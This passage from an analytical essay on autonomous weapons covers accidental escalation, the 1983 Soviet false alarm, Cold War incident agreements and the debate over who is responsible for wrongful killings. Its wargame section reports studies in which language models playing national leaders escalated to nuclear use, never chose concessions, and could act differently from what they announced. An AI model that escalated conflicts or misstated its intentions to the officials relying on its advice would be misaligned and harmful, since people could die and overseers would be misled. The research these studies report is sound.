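The calculations for the invented weapon counted only the people it would kill directly. A mistaken strike can also start or widen a war, and most of the people who die in that war may live far from the original target. A naval gun that wrongly fires on a foreign patrol boat in open water could lead to far more deaths than a drone that hits a bus. Inadvertent escalation is a widening or intensifying of conflict that no government intended. If autonomous weapons make it more likely, armed forces have a second reason to supervise them closely, which applies even when no civilians are nearby.

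### How one mistake can widen a conflict

Suppose two states claim the same stretch of sea. The northern state patrols it with armed, uncrewed boats that select their own targets. One night, the software on one of them matches a southern coastguard cutter to the profile of a missile boat, and the uncrewed boat sinks the cutter, killing nine people.

The southern government must first work out why the boat fired. Its officials can see the wreck but not the software, so they cannot tell whether the cause was a deliberate order, a disobedient officer or a programming fault. The northern government may not know either until its engineers have read the boat's records, and an immediate apology may sound like an excuse.

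The southern government may retaliate even if it suspects an accident, because its voters are angry and doing nothing might invite another attack. If it bombs the port the boats came from, southern leaders would consider this a measured reply to nine deaths, but northern leaders, who know they ordered no attack, would see it as the first deliberate act of war.

Both governments fear that the next strike will destroy the radars and missiles they would need to retaliate, so each has a reason to act before investigators finish. Reading the boat's records may take days, but leaders may have only hours to choose a response.

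The two automated forces may then set each other off. The southern navy sends out its own uncrewed boats, which are allowed to return fire. A northern boat fires a warning shot, the software on a southern boat classifies it as an attack, and within seconds every boat in range is firing. All the software may be working as designed, but neither navy could have tested the two programs together, because each keeps its own program secret. Something similar happened on the American stock market in May 2010, when automated trading helped to wipe about a trillion dollars off share prices within minutes. Exchanges can suspend trading when prices fall too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a battle between two navies.

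*AI and International Stability* (2021), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains why people might stop this sequence when machines would not. A captain can follow broad guidance such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and disregard guidance that no longer makes sense. An autonomous weapon carries out its program even when its commander would have wanted something else, and no commander can foresee every encounter in a disputed sea. Leaders who send such weapons into a crisis therefore commit in advance to actions they may regret.

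CNAS also describes a more distant danger, which some Americans call hyperwar and Chinese scholars call a battlefield "singularity". Combat would become too fast for humans to follow, and armed forces would hand control to machines to keep up with their rivals, even if they would rather not. Fear of falling behind could also lead them to cut testing short, which would make mistakes more likely.

An accidental launch can end without escalation. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state. The missile was unarmed and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India expressed regret two days later and eventually dismissed three officers.

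### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known machine error that might have led to war involved a sensor rather than a weapon. Korducki (2025) retells it in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, in a bunker near Moscow, computers analysing satellite data reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. They rated the report highly reliable, then reported four more launches.

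The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, did not believe the warning. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, so a report of only five made no sense to him. The satellite system was also new, and according to Physics Today, the more dependable ground radar showed nothing unusual. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be certain. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

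Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, disputes the common belief that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. He told Korducki that "nobody would've launched anything based on that information." Petrov was several layers down the chain of command and could neither order nor stop a launch. The alert went automatically to higher command centres, which had procedures for checking false alarms because these were fairly common. Even if every centre had believed the alert, Podvig says, Soviet leaders would have issued only a preliminary command, and would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

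Petrov's decision shows what a person can add to an automated system. He knew something about how a war would probably begin that was not built into the computers' program. But according to Podvig, the Soviet Union was safer than the popular story suggests because it had a second kind of sensor, several levels of review and a plan that allowed its leaders to wait. An autonomous weapon that fires on its own sensor reading has none of these protections unless someone provides them.

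The Petrov case is weaker evidence that human judgement is reliable. People remember Petrov because he was right, and we cannot tell from his case how often other officers would have trusted the computer, or how often a sceptical officer would dismiss a real attack. Three weeks earlier, humans had made every decision when Soviet fighters shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board.

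### Wargames and simulated crises

No war is known to have started because of an autonomous weapon's mistake, so most of the evidence comes from wargames. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND, describes one in which human players commanded forces equipped with artificial intelligence and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The report also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals between rivals, especially signals that a rival wants to calm a conflict. RAND calls the study exploratory. One game can show that such escalation is plausible, but not how often it would happen in real crises.

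RAND's players also adjusted how autonomous their systems were to signal their resolve. Handing control to a machine can make a threat more believable, because the player may be unable to stop the machine from carrying it out. Some experiments suggest that the same is true of nuclear threats backed by automated systems. A government may therefore weaken its supervision on purpose, expecting loosely supervised weapons to frighten a rival more. This could deter an attack, but it would also remove the person best placed to correct a mistake.

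Later researchers replaced the human players with language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five models run eight imaginary countries through a 14-day simulation. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and the countries chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to war. All the models escalated at first and tended towards arms races, and some of their sudden escalations went as far as nuclear weapons. None reduced tensions over the course of a simulation.

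Those results lacked a human comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) supplied one by putting 107 national security experts and simulated players through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to a later summary by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

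In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a tournament with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

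| Share of each model's games | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Eight of the actions were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one.

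Payne's game also included accidents, in which the program replaced a player's chosen action with a more violent one and only that player knew it was unintended. These occasional accidents caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and the program raised both to the maximum. The same fault would probably have done less harm if the player had chosen a diplomatic protest. An armed force should therefore supervise its weapons more tightly as a crisis worsens, although its commanders will then have less time to do so.

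These results warrant caution. Payne's tournament was small and had no human players, and he acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. Models also differ widely in how readily they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) cites tests in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In its own experiment, two simple changes to an earlier game greatly reduced escalation, so some of the aggression may come from how researchers set up the exercise. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act out a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and concluded that nobody yet knows the source of the escalation.

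We can learn very little from the games about weapons in the field. The software in a loitering munition compares shapes with a stored profile and does not reason about its reputation or a nuclear campaign, so a language model's behaviour in a game does not help predict whether the munition will strike a bus. The studies are more relevant to what happens afterwards, when the southern government might ask a language model how to respond to the sinking of its cutter. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials could come to rely on such advice and carry it out with little thought, which would in effect leave the decisions to the model.

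### How uncrewed weapons might calm a crisis

There is a serious case that uncrewed weapons make escalation less likely. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to bomb Iranian targets, then called off the attack, saying that killing a likely 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and collided with it, and the United States did not retaliate. Either president would have found restraint much harder if a crew had died.

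Lack of fear is another possible advantage. A captain who thinks a missile is coming may have to choose between firing first and losing his ship and crew. An uncrewed boat can wait, because waiting too long risks only the boat. CNAS accepts that machines are free of fear and other human biases. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, scenario exercises suggest that uncrewed systems could make a full-blown crisis more stable.

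However, the incidents of 2019 and 2023 were attacks on machines, whereas in the cutter case a machine kills nine people, and their government has no special reason to be forgiving. Restraint after the loss of a drone can also encourage more attacks on drones, since an opponent learns that they carry little risk. RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. And a machine holds fire only if someone has programmed it to. An uncrewed boat that shoots at the first sign of danger is no safer than a nervous crew, even though it feels no fear.

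Autonomous weapons could also lead governments to start more wars. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* that replacing soldiers with these weapons reduces the attacker's casualties, which makes an offensive war politically easier to start. Small conflicts between equally strong states would become more common, and some of them would escalate.

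A government that starts a war because few of its own soldiers will die is making a deliberate choice. Its generals could test every weapon and watch every attack, and the war would still take place. Better supervision could even make the decision easier by making the weapons more dependable. The remedies lie with parliaments and voters, and with the law on when states may use force. Supervision can do much more about loss of control within a conflict, where a weapon does something its government did not want. The loss of a drone provokes little anger, which can be a reason to welcome drones, but it also makes the decision to send them easier.

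### A small chance of a very large loss

The invented example shows how much escalation could matter. In 1,000 engagements, the original weapon misidentified five targets and killed 15 civilians. Now suppose that each mistake has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a wider war, and that such a war would kill 100,000 people. The five mistakes then add

5 × 1/10,000 × 100,000 = 50

expected deaths to the original 15, for a total of 65. There is only about a 1 in 2,000 chance that any wider war happens at all. Yet the war accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected deaths.

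Counting deaths from an accidental war can reverse an earlier result. The more accurate machine made one mistake in 1,000 engagements, and a reviewer who caught 60% of its mistakes saved 1.8 lives on average. But two soldiers died because review caused delays, so Hand's rule, which compares the burden of a precaution with the harm it prevents, did not require review. If the one mistake might also start a war, whether the rule requires review depends on how likely that is.

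| Chance that a mistake starts a wider war | Extra expected deaths, original weapon | Lives that review saves, more accurate machine | Does Hand's rule require review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | 61.8 | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 7.8 | Yes |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 2.4 | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 1.86 | No |

The answer changes when the chance that a mistaken strike leads to a wider war is about 1 in 300,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small. If none of n mistaken strikes led to a wider war, we could be 95% confident only that the chance was below about 3/n, so showing that it was under 1 in 300,000 would take about 900,000 such strikes. Even that record would be of little use, because the risk of escalation from a mistake in the fifth year of a war differs from the risk on a tense border in peacetime.

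The multiplication also treats the five mistakes as separate events. If one software fault caused all five on the same afternoon, the other side would probably see an organised attack, and the chance of a wider war could be far greater than five times the chance from a single mistake.

Without a reliable estimate of the probability of accidental war, people can choose one that gives the answer they want. A critic of autonomous weapons can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough war, while a commander can call the risk negligible. Precautions may also risk war, since the loss of a ship that hesitated could draw its country into one.

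Commanders can still compare situations without knowing the exact odds. Sinking a neutral nuclear power's patrol boat is more likely to start a new war than striking the wrong lorry behind an existing front line. Destroying an early-warning radar is more dangerous than destroying a fuel depot, because the other side may take it as preparation for a nuclear attack. These comparisons support strict limits on where autonomous weapons may go and what they may attack, but give much less support to reviewing every engagement in a war already under way.

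### Duties that states have already accepted

States have agreed to supervise some of their forces more closely to reduce the danger of accidental war. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War. Each side promised to maintain its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and to improve them as it thought necessary. If one side had an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, it had to tell the other immediately and try to make the weapon harmless. Each side also had to give notice of certain missile launches, and of unidentified objects on its warning systems if they could create a risk of nuclear war.

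The Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1972, dealt with warships and aircraft that were following and harassing each other. It required ships to keep well clear of one another and barred them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Aircraft commanders had to use the greatest caution when approaching the other side's ships. Naval officers from the two countries met every year to review incidents. CNAS notes that the agreement has a reputation for reducing the risk of escalation.

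In 1989, the two governments extended this approach with the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covered accidental entry into the other side's territory, dangerous use of lasers, interference with command networks, and disruption in areas both sides had marked for special caution. Commanders had to halt such activities quickly and settle any incident peacefully.

Nuclear forces also have internal safeguards. Under the American two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other. From 1962, the United States fitted electronic locks to its nuclear weapons in Europe, so that troops could not arm them without a code from higher authority. A locked weapon stays harmless if its crew loses contact with headquarters, whereas the loitering munition that hit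 the bus kept searching when its link failed.

American submarines had no code locks on their missiles throughout the Cold War, partly because a surprise attack might have cut the crews off from anyone who could send the code. Armed forces now give a similar reason for making drones autonomous, since jamming can cut drones off from their operators. But launching a missile from a submarine still required several members of a disciplined crew to cooperate.

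In the most recent commitment, made in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and spoke of the need to develop military artificial intelligence prudently. Their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. It also leaves open how much a leader may rely on a computer's warning or advice before making that decision.

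These commitments are good evidence that governments accept special duties when a mistake could start a very large war. The 1971 agreement requires each party to warn its rival about a fault in its own equipment, which ordinary care seldom requires. But governments chose these duties and owe them mainly to each other, and the wording often leaves them much discretion. Most of the rules were also written for nuclear weapons or for encounters between two nuclear superpowers. The precedents therefore support strict supervision more strongly for an armed drone near a nuclear rival's fleet than for one on an existing battlefield.

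### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS proposed in 2021 that states build on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement with an "international autonomous incidents agreement", mainly for the air and the sea. It would set rules for how autonomous systems behave when they meet another country's forces. States could also tell each other when they were sending such systems into disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. The agreement could be useful without being legally binding, as long as everyone knew what to expect.

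Arms control is difficult for autonomous weapons partly because an inspector cannot see from outside how a weapon's software works. The proposal is meant to avoid this problem by relying on behavior that other navies can see, namely whether an uncrewed boat keeps its distance and whether it fires first. The 1972 agreement relied on the same kind of evidence, since nobody had to inspect a ship's computers to know that it was aiming its guns.

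CNAS discusses two further measures. States could put lights, paint or radio signals on autonomous systems to show how autonomous they are, but rivals would believe the markings only if there were little to gain from lying. Governments could also keep autonomous systems out of certain areas. But the most dangerous areas are often ones that several countries claim, and a government may fear that keeping its systems out would weaken its claim.

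Work on the idea is at an early stage. The charity Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. One participant at the resulting workshop believed that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) then developed proposals for uncrewed systems in the Indo-Pacific. The news site Breaking Defense reports that experts in a tabletop game CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution favoured new safety rules for American and allied drones, even if China rejected or broke them.

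The existing agreements do not automatically cover uncrewed vessels and aircraft. The 1972 text defines a warship as a vessel with a crew under naval discipline, and it applies only to manned aircraft. War on the Rocks points out that the Russian fighter's behaviour over the Black Sea would have violated the agreement if the American drone had carried a pilot. New definitions could extend the agreement to uncrewed craft.

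It is harder to replace the judgement that the old rules left to captains and pilots. A programmer must turn "well clear" into a distance, and "greatest caution" into limits on speed and course. Software would follow the rule more consistently than a young pilot showing off, but opponents could exploit that consistency, for instance by surrounding a boat they knew would never fire first. In December 2016, a Chinese naval crew took an American underwater drone from the South China Sea and returned it a few days later.

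Rules also fail when breaking them brings a large military advantage. CNAS gives the example of prize law, which once governed attacks on merchant ships. Submarines in the First World War could not easily comply, because surfacing exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. A rule that an autonomous weapon must contact a human before firing could fail in the same way under heavy jamming. The United States and China signed agreements on air and sea encounters in 1998 and 2014, but incidents have continued even in peacetime. War on the Rocks adds that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis.

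The Cold War agreements also involved two governments with firm control over a limited number of expensive ships and aircraft. Dozens of states and some armed groups can now buy or build drones. A hotline between two capitals helps little if neither government knows who launched the drone that fired.

The precedents are therefore most useful for patrols before a war begins, when jamming is less common, commanders usually have more time, and both sides still want to avoid a fight. Without waiting for a treaty, a navy could announce that its autonomous boats will fire only after someone has fired on them, which CNAS calls a "shoot-second posture". It could also program them to stop attacking whenever they lose contact with their operators. The software would still have to distinguish an attack from a warning shot or a flare, and the navy would lose some boats to opponents who fired first. But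 the rule would have saved the nine crew members of the cutter in the example, which had not fired at anyone.

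## Who is morally responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

If an autonomous, uncrewed boat sinks a foreign cutter that fired on nobody, the government that launched it owes the cutter's country an explanation, and the dead sailors' families will want to know who was at fault. An inquiry into an ordinary warship would start with the officer who gave the order to fire, but nobody gave that order on the uncrewed boat. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can fairly be blamed, which they call a responsibility gap.

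### Sparrow's argument

In the 2000s the US Army was planning a "robot army" for 2012. With that project in mind, Sparrow (2007) asked in *Killer Robots* who should be held responsible for a machine's war crimes. He imagined an aircraft, controlled by sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. The aircraft has reasons for the attack, but none that could justify it, and a human pilot who did the same would face trial.

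Sparrow's argument runs as follows.

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, its designers, its commander and the machine itself all fail to qualify.
3. Armies therefore may not use such weapons.

On this argument, the designers are not responsible because they set out to build a system that learns from experience, and if they succeed, they can no longer predict or control what it does. If they also warned the buyer that it might attack the wrong targets, the buyer accepted that risk. This assumes that people are responsible only for outcomes they could have foreseen in some detail, so knowing that the weapon will sometimes do something unexpected would not be enough to make them responsible.

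Sparrow argues that the commander is not responsible for the wrongful deaths, comparing her to an officer whose subordinate disobeys. That officer is responsible for her orders, but not for what the subordinate did against them. The comparison assumes that the machine's choice separates the commander from the deaths as a soldier's choice would. An artillery officer does not have this excuse, because a shell makes no choices.

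The weapon itself cannot be held morally responsible, because a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. A machine that could suffer would probably be a full moral agent, and sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put a moral agent at risk.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman points out that Sparrow is writing about future machines with something like beliefs, values and perhaps desires. The loitering munition that struck the bus had none of these, so Sparrow's argument does not clearly apply to it.

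*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes an earlier version of Sparrow's argument that assumes less. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer or operator is held responsible for what it does. Matthias argues that this is fair only if they can predict its behaviour, which they cannot do with a machine that learns, such as a medical system that learned to recognise lung cancer cells in microscope images. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap. Sparrow instead rejects autonomous weapons because he thinks just war has a special requirement that someone be responsible for each killing.

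Sparrow bases that condition on an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even an attacker must treat the victim as a person and not merely as part of a situation. Simpson and Müller reply that what counts as disrespect depends partly on custom. They point out that few people now think artillery disrespectful, and they expect robots to become just as familiar. The comparison answers only part of Sparrow's worry, though, because an inquiry can ask a gun crew why it fired, which it cannot do with a robot.

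Sparrow's position later became more qualified. His paper *Robots and respect* reviews the usual criticisms of autonomous weapons and finds that none rules out some constrained uses against particular kinds of target. It then looks for a deeper objection in the foundations of just war theory. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects Sparrow's claim about responsibility but still opposes letting drones make life-and-death decisions. According to Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) in *Lethal Military Robots*, its reason is that only beings capable of responsibility should make such choices.

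### Child soldiers, bridges and acceptable failure

Sparrow thinks autonomy comes in degrees. He places child soldiers and autonomous weapons in a grey area between tools and full moral agents, where an agent chooses well enough to free its supervisor from responsibility but not well enough to bear responsibility itself.

Simpson and Müller accept that there is a grey area in which no one is fully responsible for a killing. When two ten-year-old boys in England murdered a toddler in 1993, no one was fully responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. But Simpson and Müller deny that this excuses anyone who arms a child. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa, and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings by the children they abducted and trained. Someone who hands a learner driver the keys and walks away is likewise negligent, even if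 the learner is nearly competent.

The comparison is strong when the adult knows, as Kony did, that the child cannot do the job. It does not settle the case of a commander whose weapon passed honest and thorough tests and then failed. Simpson and Müller turn to engineering for this case.

They define a "tolerance level" as the reliability a system ought to have, given its cost, its benefits and who would suffer if it failed. Suppose a bridge collapses. If a driver took a seven-ton lorry across a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is responsible. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if the cause was a flood expected once in 300 years, and a stronger bridge would have wasted money needed elsewhere, nobody is to blame.

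With some products, a single failure does not show whether the product meets its standard. Suppose an antimalarial drug is allowed to cause hallucinations in no more than one patient in 1,000. One hallucinating patient does not show that the drug exceeds that limit. Its maker may owe the patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong by selling the drug.

Public authorities would set the tolerance level for weapons and license only designs that meet it. Engineers would build to that level, and commanders would keep to the approved conditions of use. Anyone who failed in these duties would be to blame for the resulting deaths. Even if everyone did their part, the weapon might still kill some civilians, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility. They think deploying the weapon could still be permissible, even though such deaths would infringe the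 victims' rights.

The victims' side could object that the bargain is unfair because the attacker's soldiers stay at home while the people under the drones bear the risk. Simpson and Müller answer with a set of imaginary policies for 20 million people, extending an example by the philosopher James Lenman.

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
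| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times less safe than if nobody had acted, so those people could reasonably refuse it. Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves everyone safer than before. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can resemble G if civilians face less risk than they would from an all-human force and that risk is as low as the technology allows.

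The result assumes that the army would otherwise have fought much the same campaign with soldiers, but cheap weapons may lead to a larger campaign. In the earlier invented example, a more accurate weapon killed more civilians because the force used it far more often. A weapon used like that fails the first condition, so a regulator would have to look at how the force uses the weapon as well as at its test scores.

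Their account also shows that Sparrow's first premise is ambiguous. If "responsible" means blameworthy, the premise is too strict for any war, because a careful gun crew with a misprinted map can kill civilians through no fault of its own. If it means answerable, an army with autonomous weapons can satisfy the premise, since the families can demand an explanation from the commander and the ministry. Sparrow's best reply is that the aircraft in his example chose to kill surrendering men, so their deaths were not an accident. But the more that choice resembles a human crime, the less the example applies to weapons that now exist.

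### What a commander answers for

Schieman denies that there is a responsibility gap. He argues that war is a collective act in which soldiers never pursue purely private ends, so responsibility for killing has always been shared between the soldiers and those who direct them.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private who murdered four members of an Iraqi family with the help of other soldiers. Green had needed a waiver to enlist because of his criminal record. Before the murders, he told a military mental health team four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he said something similar to his battalion commander. Schieman argues that Green's leaders were also to blame, because they kept an armed man on duty despite overwhelming evidence that he could not tell whom he was allowed to kill. Nobody thinks the commander's failure made Green less guilty. An autonomous weapon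 is similarly unable to tell whom it is allowed to kill, though it has no malice.

Schieman finds a closer precedent in the Captor, a US Navy mine that entered service in the late 1970s. It lay under water and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. Any such device has an error rate, so the Navy was responsible for laying the mines where few civilian ships would pass, and only when hostilities justified attacking submarines. He would have commanders treat new weapons the same way, setting tighter limits on where and when a weapon operates if it is less capable of judgment.

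Green's leaders ignored plain warnings, so his case does not cover weapons that give no warning. In those cases, it is harder to say what the commander did wrong. Schieman answers the complaint that blaming her would be unfair with "so much the worse for fairness", since command has always been a heavy burden. This is a weak argument for blaming her. A navy can dismiss a captain whose ship runs aground while she sleeps, and make her explain why it happened, but deciding that her job is a hard one does not make her deserve blame.

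Johannes Himmelreich defends commanders' responsibility differently in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). He argues that the case for a responsibility gap depends on commanders having no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm, and that they do have such control. In his view, superiors can be responsible because they are in command. The bus case makes this plausible. The commander could not steer the munition after the link failed, but the passengers would have lived if she had kept it on the ground or picked an emptier road. Someone who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park has the same sort of control, even without knowing whom it will bite.

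Control of this kind removes one of Sparrow's two reasons for excusing the commander, but not the other, which concerns foresight. If a hidden defect had caused the strike, she would have had just as much control over the launch, yet few people would blame her. How much she is to blame therefore depends on what she knew about the weapon and the road, and on what she should have found out.

### From the commander to the designer

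Royakkers and Olsthoorn consider the responsibility of everyone in the chain. They hold that people are responsible for what they do freely and knowingly, and that "knowingly" includes what they ought to have known. By this test, the commander is normally responsible even for a weapon that learns.

For weapons too unpredictable for that, Royakkers and Olsthoorn take up a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens. A sufficiently senior officer could agree in advance to take responsibility for everything the weapon does. If no officer would agree, the army should not deploy it. Royakkers and Olsthoorn think this answers Sparrow, because the officer has accepted responsibility freely.

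The proposal works better as a precaution than as a way to assign blame. An officer who had to sign would want to see the test results first, and might refuse. But promising to take the blame cannot make her guilty. If she signed after every reasonable check and the weapon then failed, punishing her would be like jailing someone who volunteered to serve another person's sentence. Her signature can oblige her to explain the failure, to resign or to see that the victims' families receive help.

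Designers have more influence than Sparrow allows. Royakkers and Olsthoorn report that other researchers have objected that even a learning weapon acts within limits its designers set. An engineer who cannot predict each attack can still decide whether the weapon keeps learning during a mission and whether it has an emergency stop. Much simpler weapons can also have serious malfunctions. In South Africa in 2007, a robotic gun went out of control and fired hundreds of explosive rounds, killing nine soldiers and seriously injuring fourteen.

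Sparrow thinks that designers who disclose a weapon's limitation pass responsibility to the buyer. Royakkers and Olsthoorn object that designers have a duty not to supply a weapon with an unacceptable flaw, even if they disclose it. They want regulators to require risk assessment before armed forces adopt autonomous weapons widely, partly because laboratory tests cannot reproduce the confusion of battle. They also report Armin Krishnan's suggestion that the armed force should withdraw every robot of the same type after an accident.

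Even so, they conclude that some gaps in responsibility are unavoidable. When dozens of engineers, officials and officers have each contributed a little, it may be impossible to establish anyone's share. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

### Whether the army itself can be responsible

One way to deal with the problem of many hands is to look for responsibility in the group. The philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) does this without treating the army as a person. On his account, people act jointly when each intentionally does a part, believing that together they will achieve an end they share. In his example, a soldier reports a man apparently burying a bomb, a drone crew films the man, analysts confirm what he is doing, the commander gives the order and the operator fires. Each is individually responsible for their own part and jointly responsible with the others for the death.

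This account fits a planned attack better than the bus case, because nobody aimed at the passengers and an engineer who trained the software three years earlier shared no plan with the commander. Miller extends the account to joint omissions. He also argues that politicians and commanders are responsible for bad outcomes if they knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable and used it anyway. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility.

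Even this will not cover some failures. Suppose one team fits the munition with a cheaper camera and another updates its software. Each change is sound on its own, but together they cause the munition to misidentify buses as armoured vehicles. If testing the changes together was nobody's job, then nobody neglected a duty by failing to do it. Miller proposes giving an officer the duty to test every combination, which would make that officer responsible for any failure to test. This assigns responsibility only for future failures, though the leaders who set up the programme may be to blame for not seeing the need earlier.

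Other philosophers think an organisation can itself be responsible. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can form judgements that differ from those of its members. A board, for example, might be allowed to approve the munition for a stretch of road only if the software is reliable and the road has no civilian traffic.

| | Is the software reliable? | Is the road clear? | Should the board approve? |
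|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each question separately and follows the results, it approves the munition, although two of its three members think it should not. After the strike, B and C can truthfully say they opposed the munition. A voted with the majority on both questions. List and Pettit hold that a group is fit to bear responsibility when it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and assess what is at stake, and controls what it does. A defence ministry meets those conditions.

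Critics can object that a ministry, like the machine in Sparrow's argument about punishment, cannot be guilty because it cannot suffer. Fines fall on taxpayers, who may have opposed the war. Miller points out that human beings make up a corporation or an army, and what they do is what it does, whereas no humans make up a robot in that way. A ministry can therefore understand a moral complaint through its officials and change its rules in response. Whether it can be guilty in its own right remains disputed, but that matters little to what the families can ask of it, because it has the records and the money and will still exist when the commander has retired.

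The most sweeping rejection of the gap comes from Filler, a military author. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler's 2026 chapter from a US defence studies centre, argues that any accountability gap is the "result of deliberate or negligent institutional choice". It arises when leaders choose to buy a system that nobody understands, or fail to record who accepted its risks. In Filler's view, a commander who cannot explain when a system is reliable has not earned the authority to use it for lethal action. Filler separates traceability, a technical record of how a system reached its output, from accountability, which requires a person who must answer for the result, so detailed logs can help identify that person but cannot take their place.

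Filler is right about most of the gaps in this debate, since people could have closed them with better tests, narrower limits or clearer roles, but not about all of them, because an institution can choose well and still be unlucky. The chapter accepts that leaders may have to choose between options that all cause harm, and that even a justified killing leaves a moral burden, which is different from fault.

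### Finding fault in earlier decisions

Under a heightened duty of supervision, investigators can consider the people who tested the munition, approved it and chose the road, as well as anyone who could have stopped it in its last seconds. There may be nobody in that last group. Because the weapon is so dangerous, the people who made the earlier decisions each had to do more than would be enough for ordinary equipment.

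Under a heightened duty, unpredictability that designers and commanders knew about is a reason not to use the weapon, or to use it only where a mistake would do little harm, whereas Sparrow treats unpredictability as an excuse for them. Miller's examples of restrictions on use are preventing the weapon from learning during a mission, giving it a small warhead and a short range, and keeping it to areas that civilians have left.

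The duty also affects how much testing is enough. If a weapon makes no mistakes in 60 realistic trials, its makers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 5%. To show that the rate is below 0.5%, they would need about 600 such trials without a mistake. An official who approves the weapon after 60 trials cannot fairly call the strike on the bus unforeseeable, because nobody tested enough to find out how likely such errors were.

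| What the inquiry into the bus finds | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| An official hid test results showing that the software confused buses with armoured vehicles | That official |
| The ministry approved the munition after 60 trials | Those who approved it |
| The commander used it in conditions for which nobody had tested it | The commander |
| Two sound technical changes interacted badly, and nobody had the job of testing them together | Possibly the programme's leaders |
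| Testing was thorough and the limits were tight, but one of the few expected errors occurred | Nobody |
| A part failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed | Nobody |

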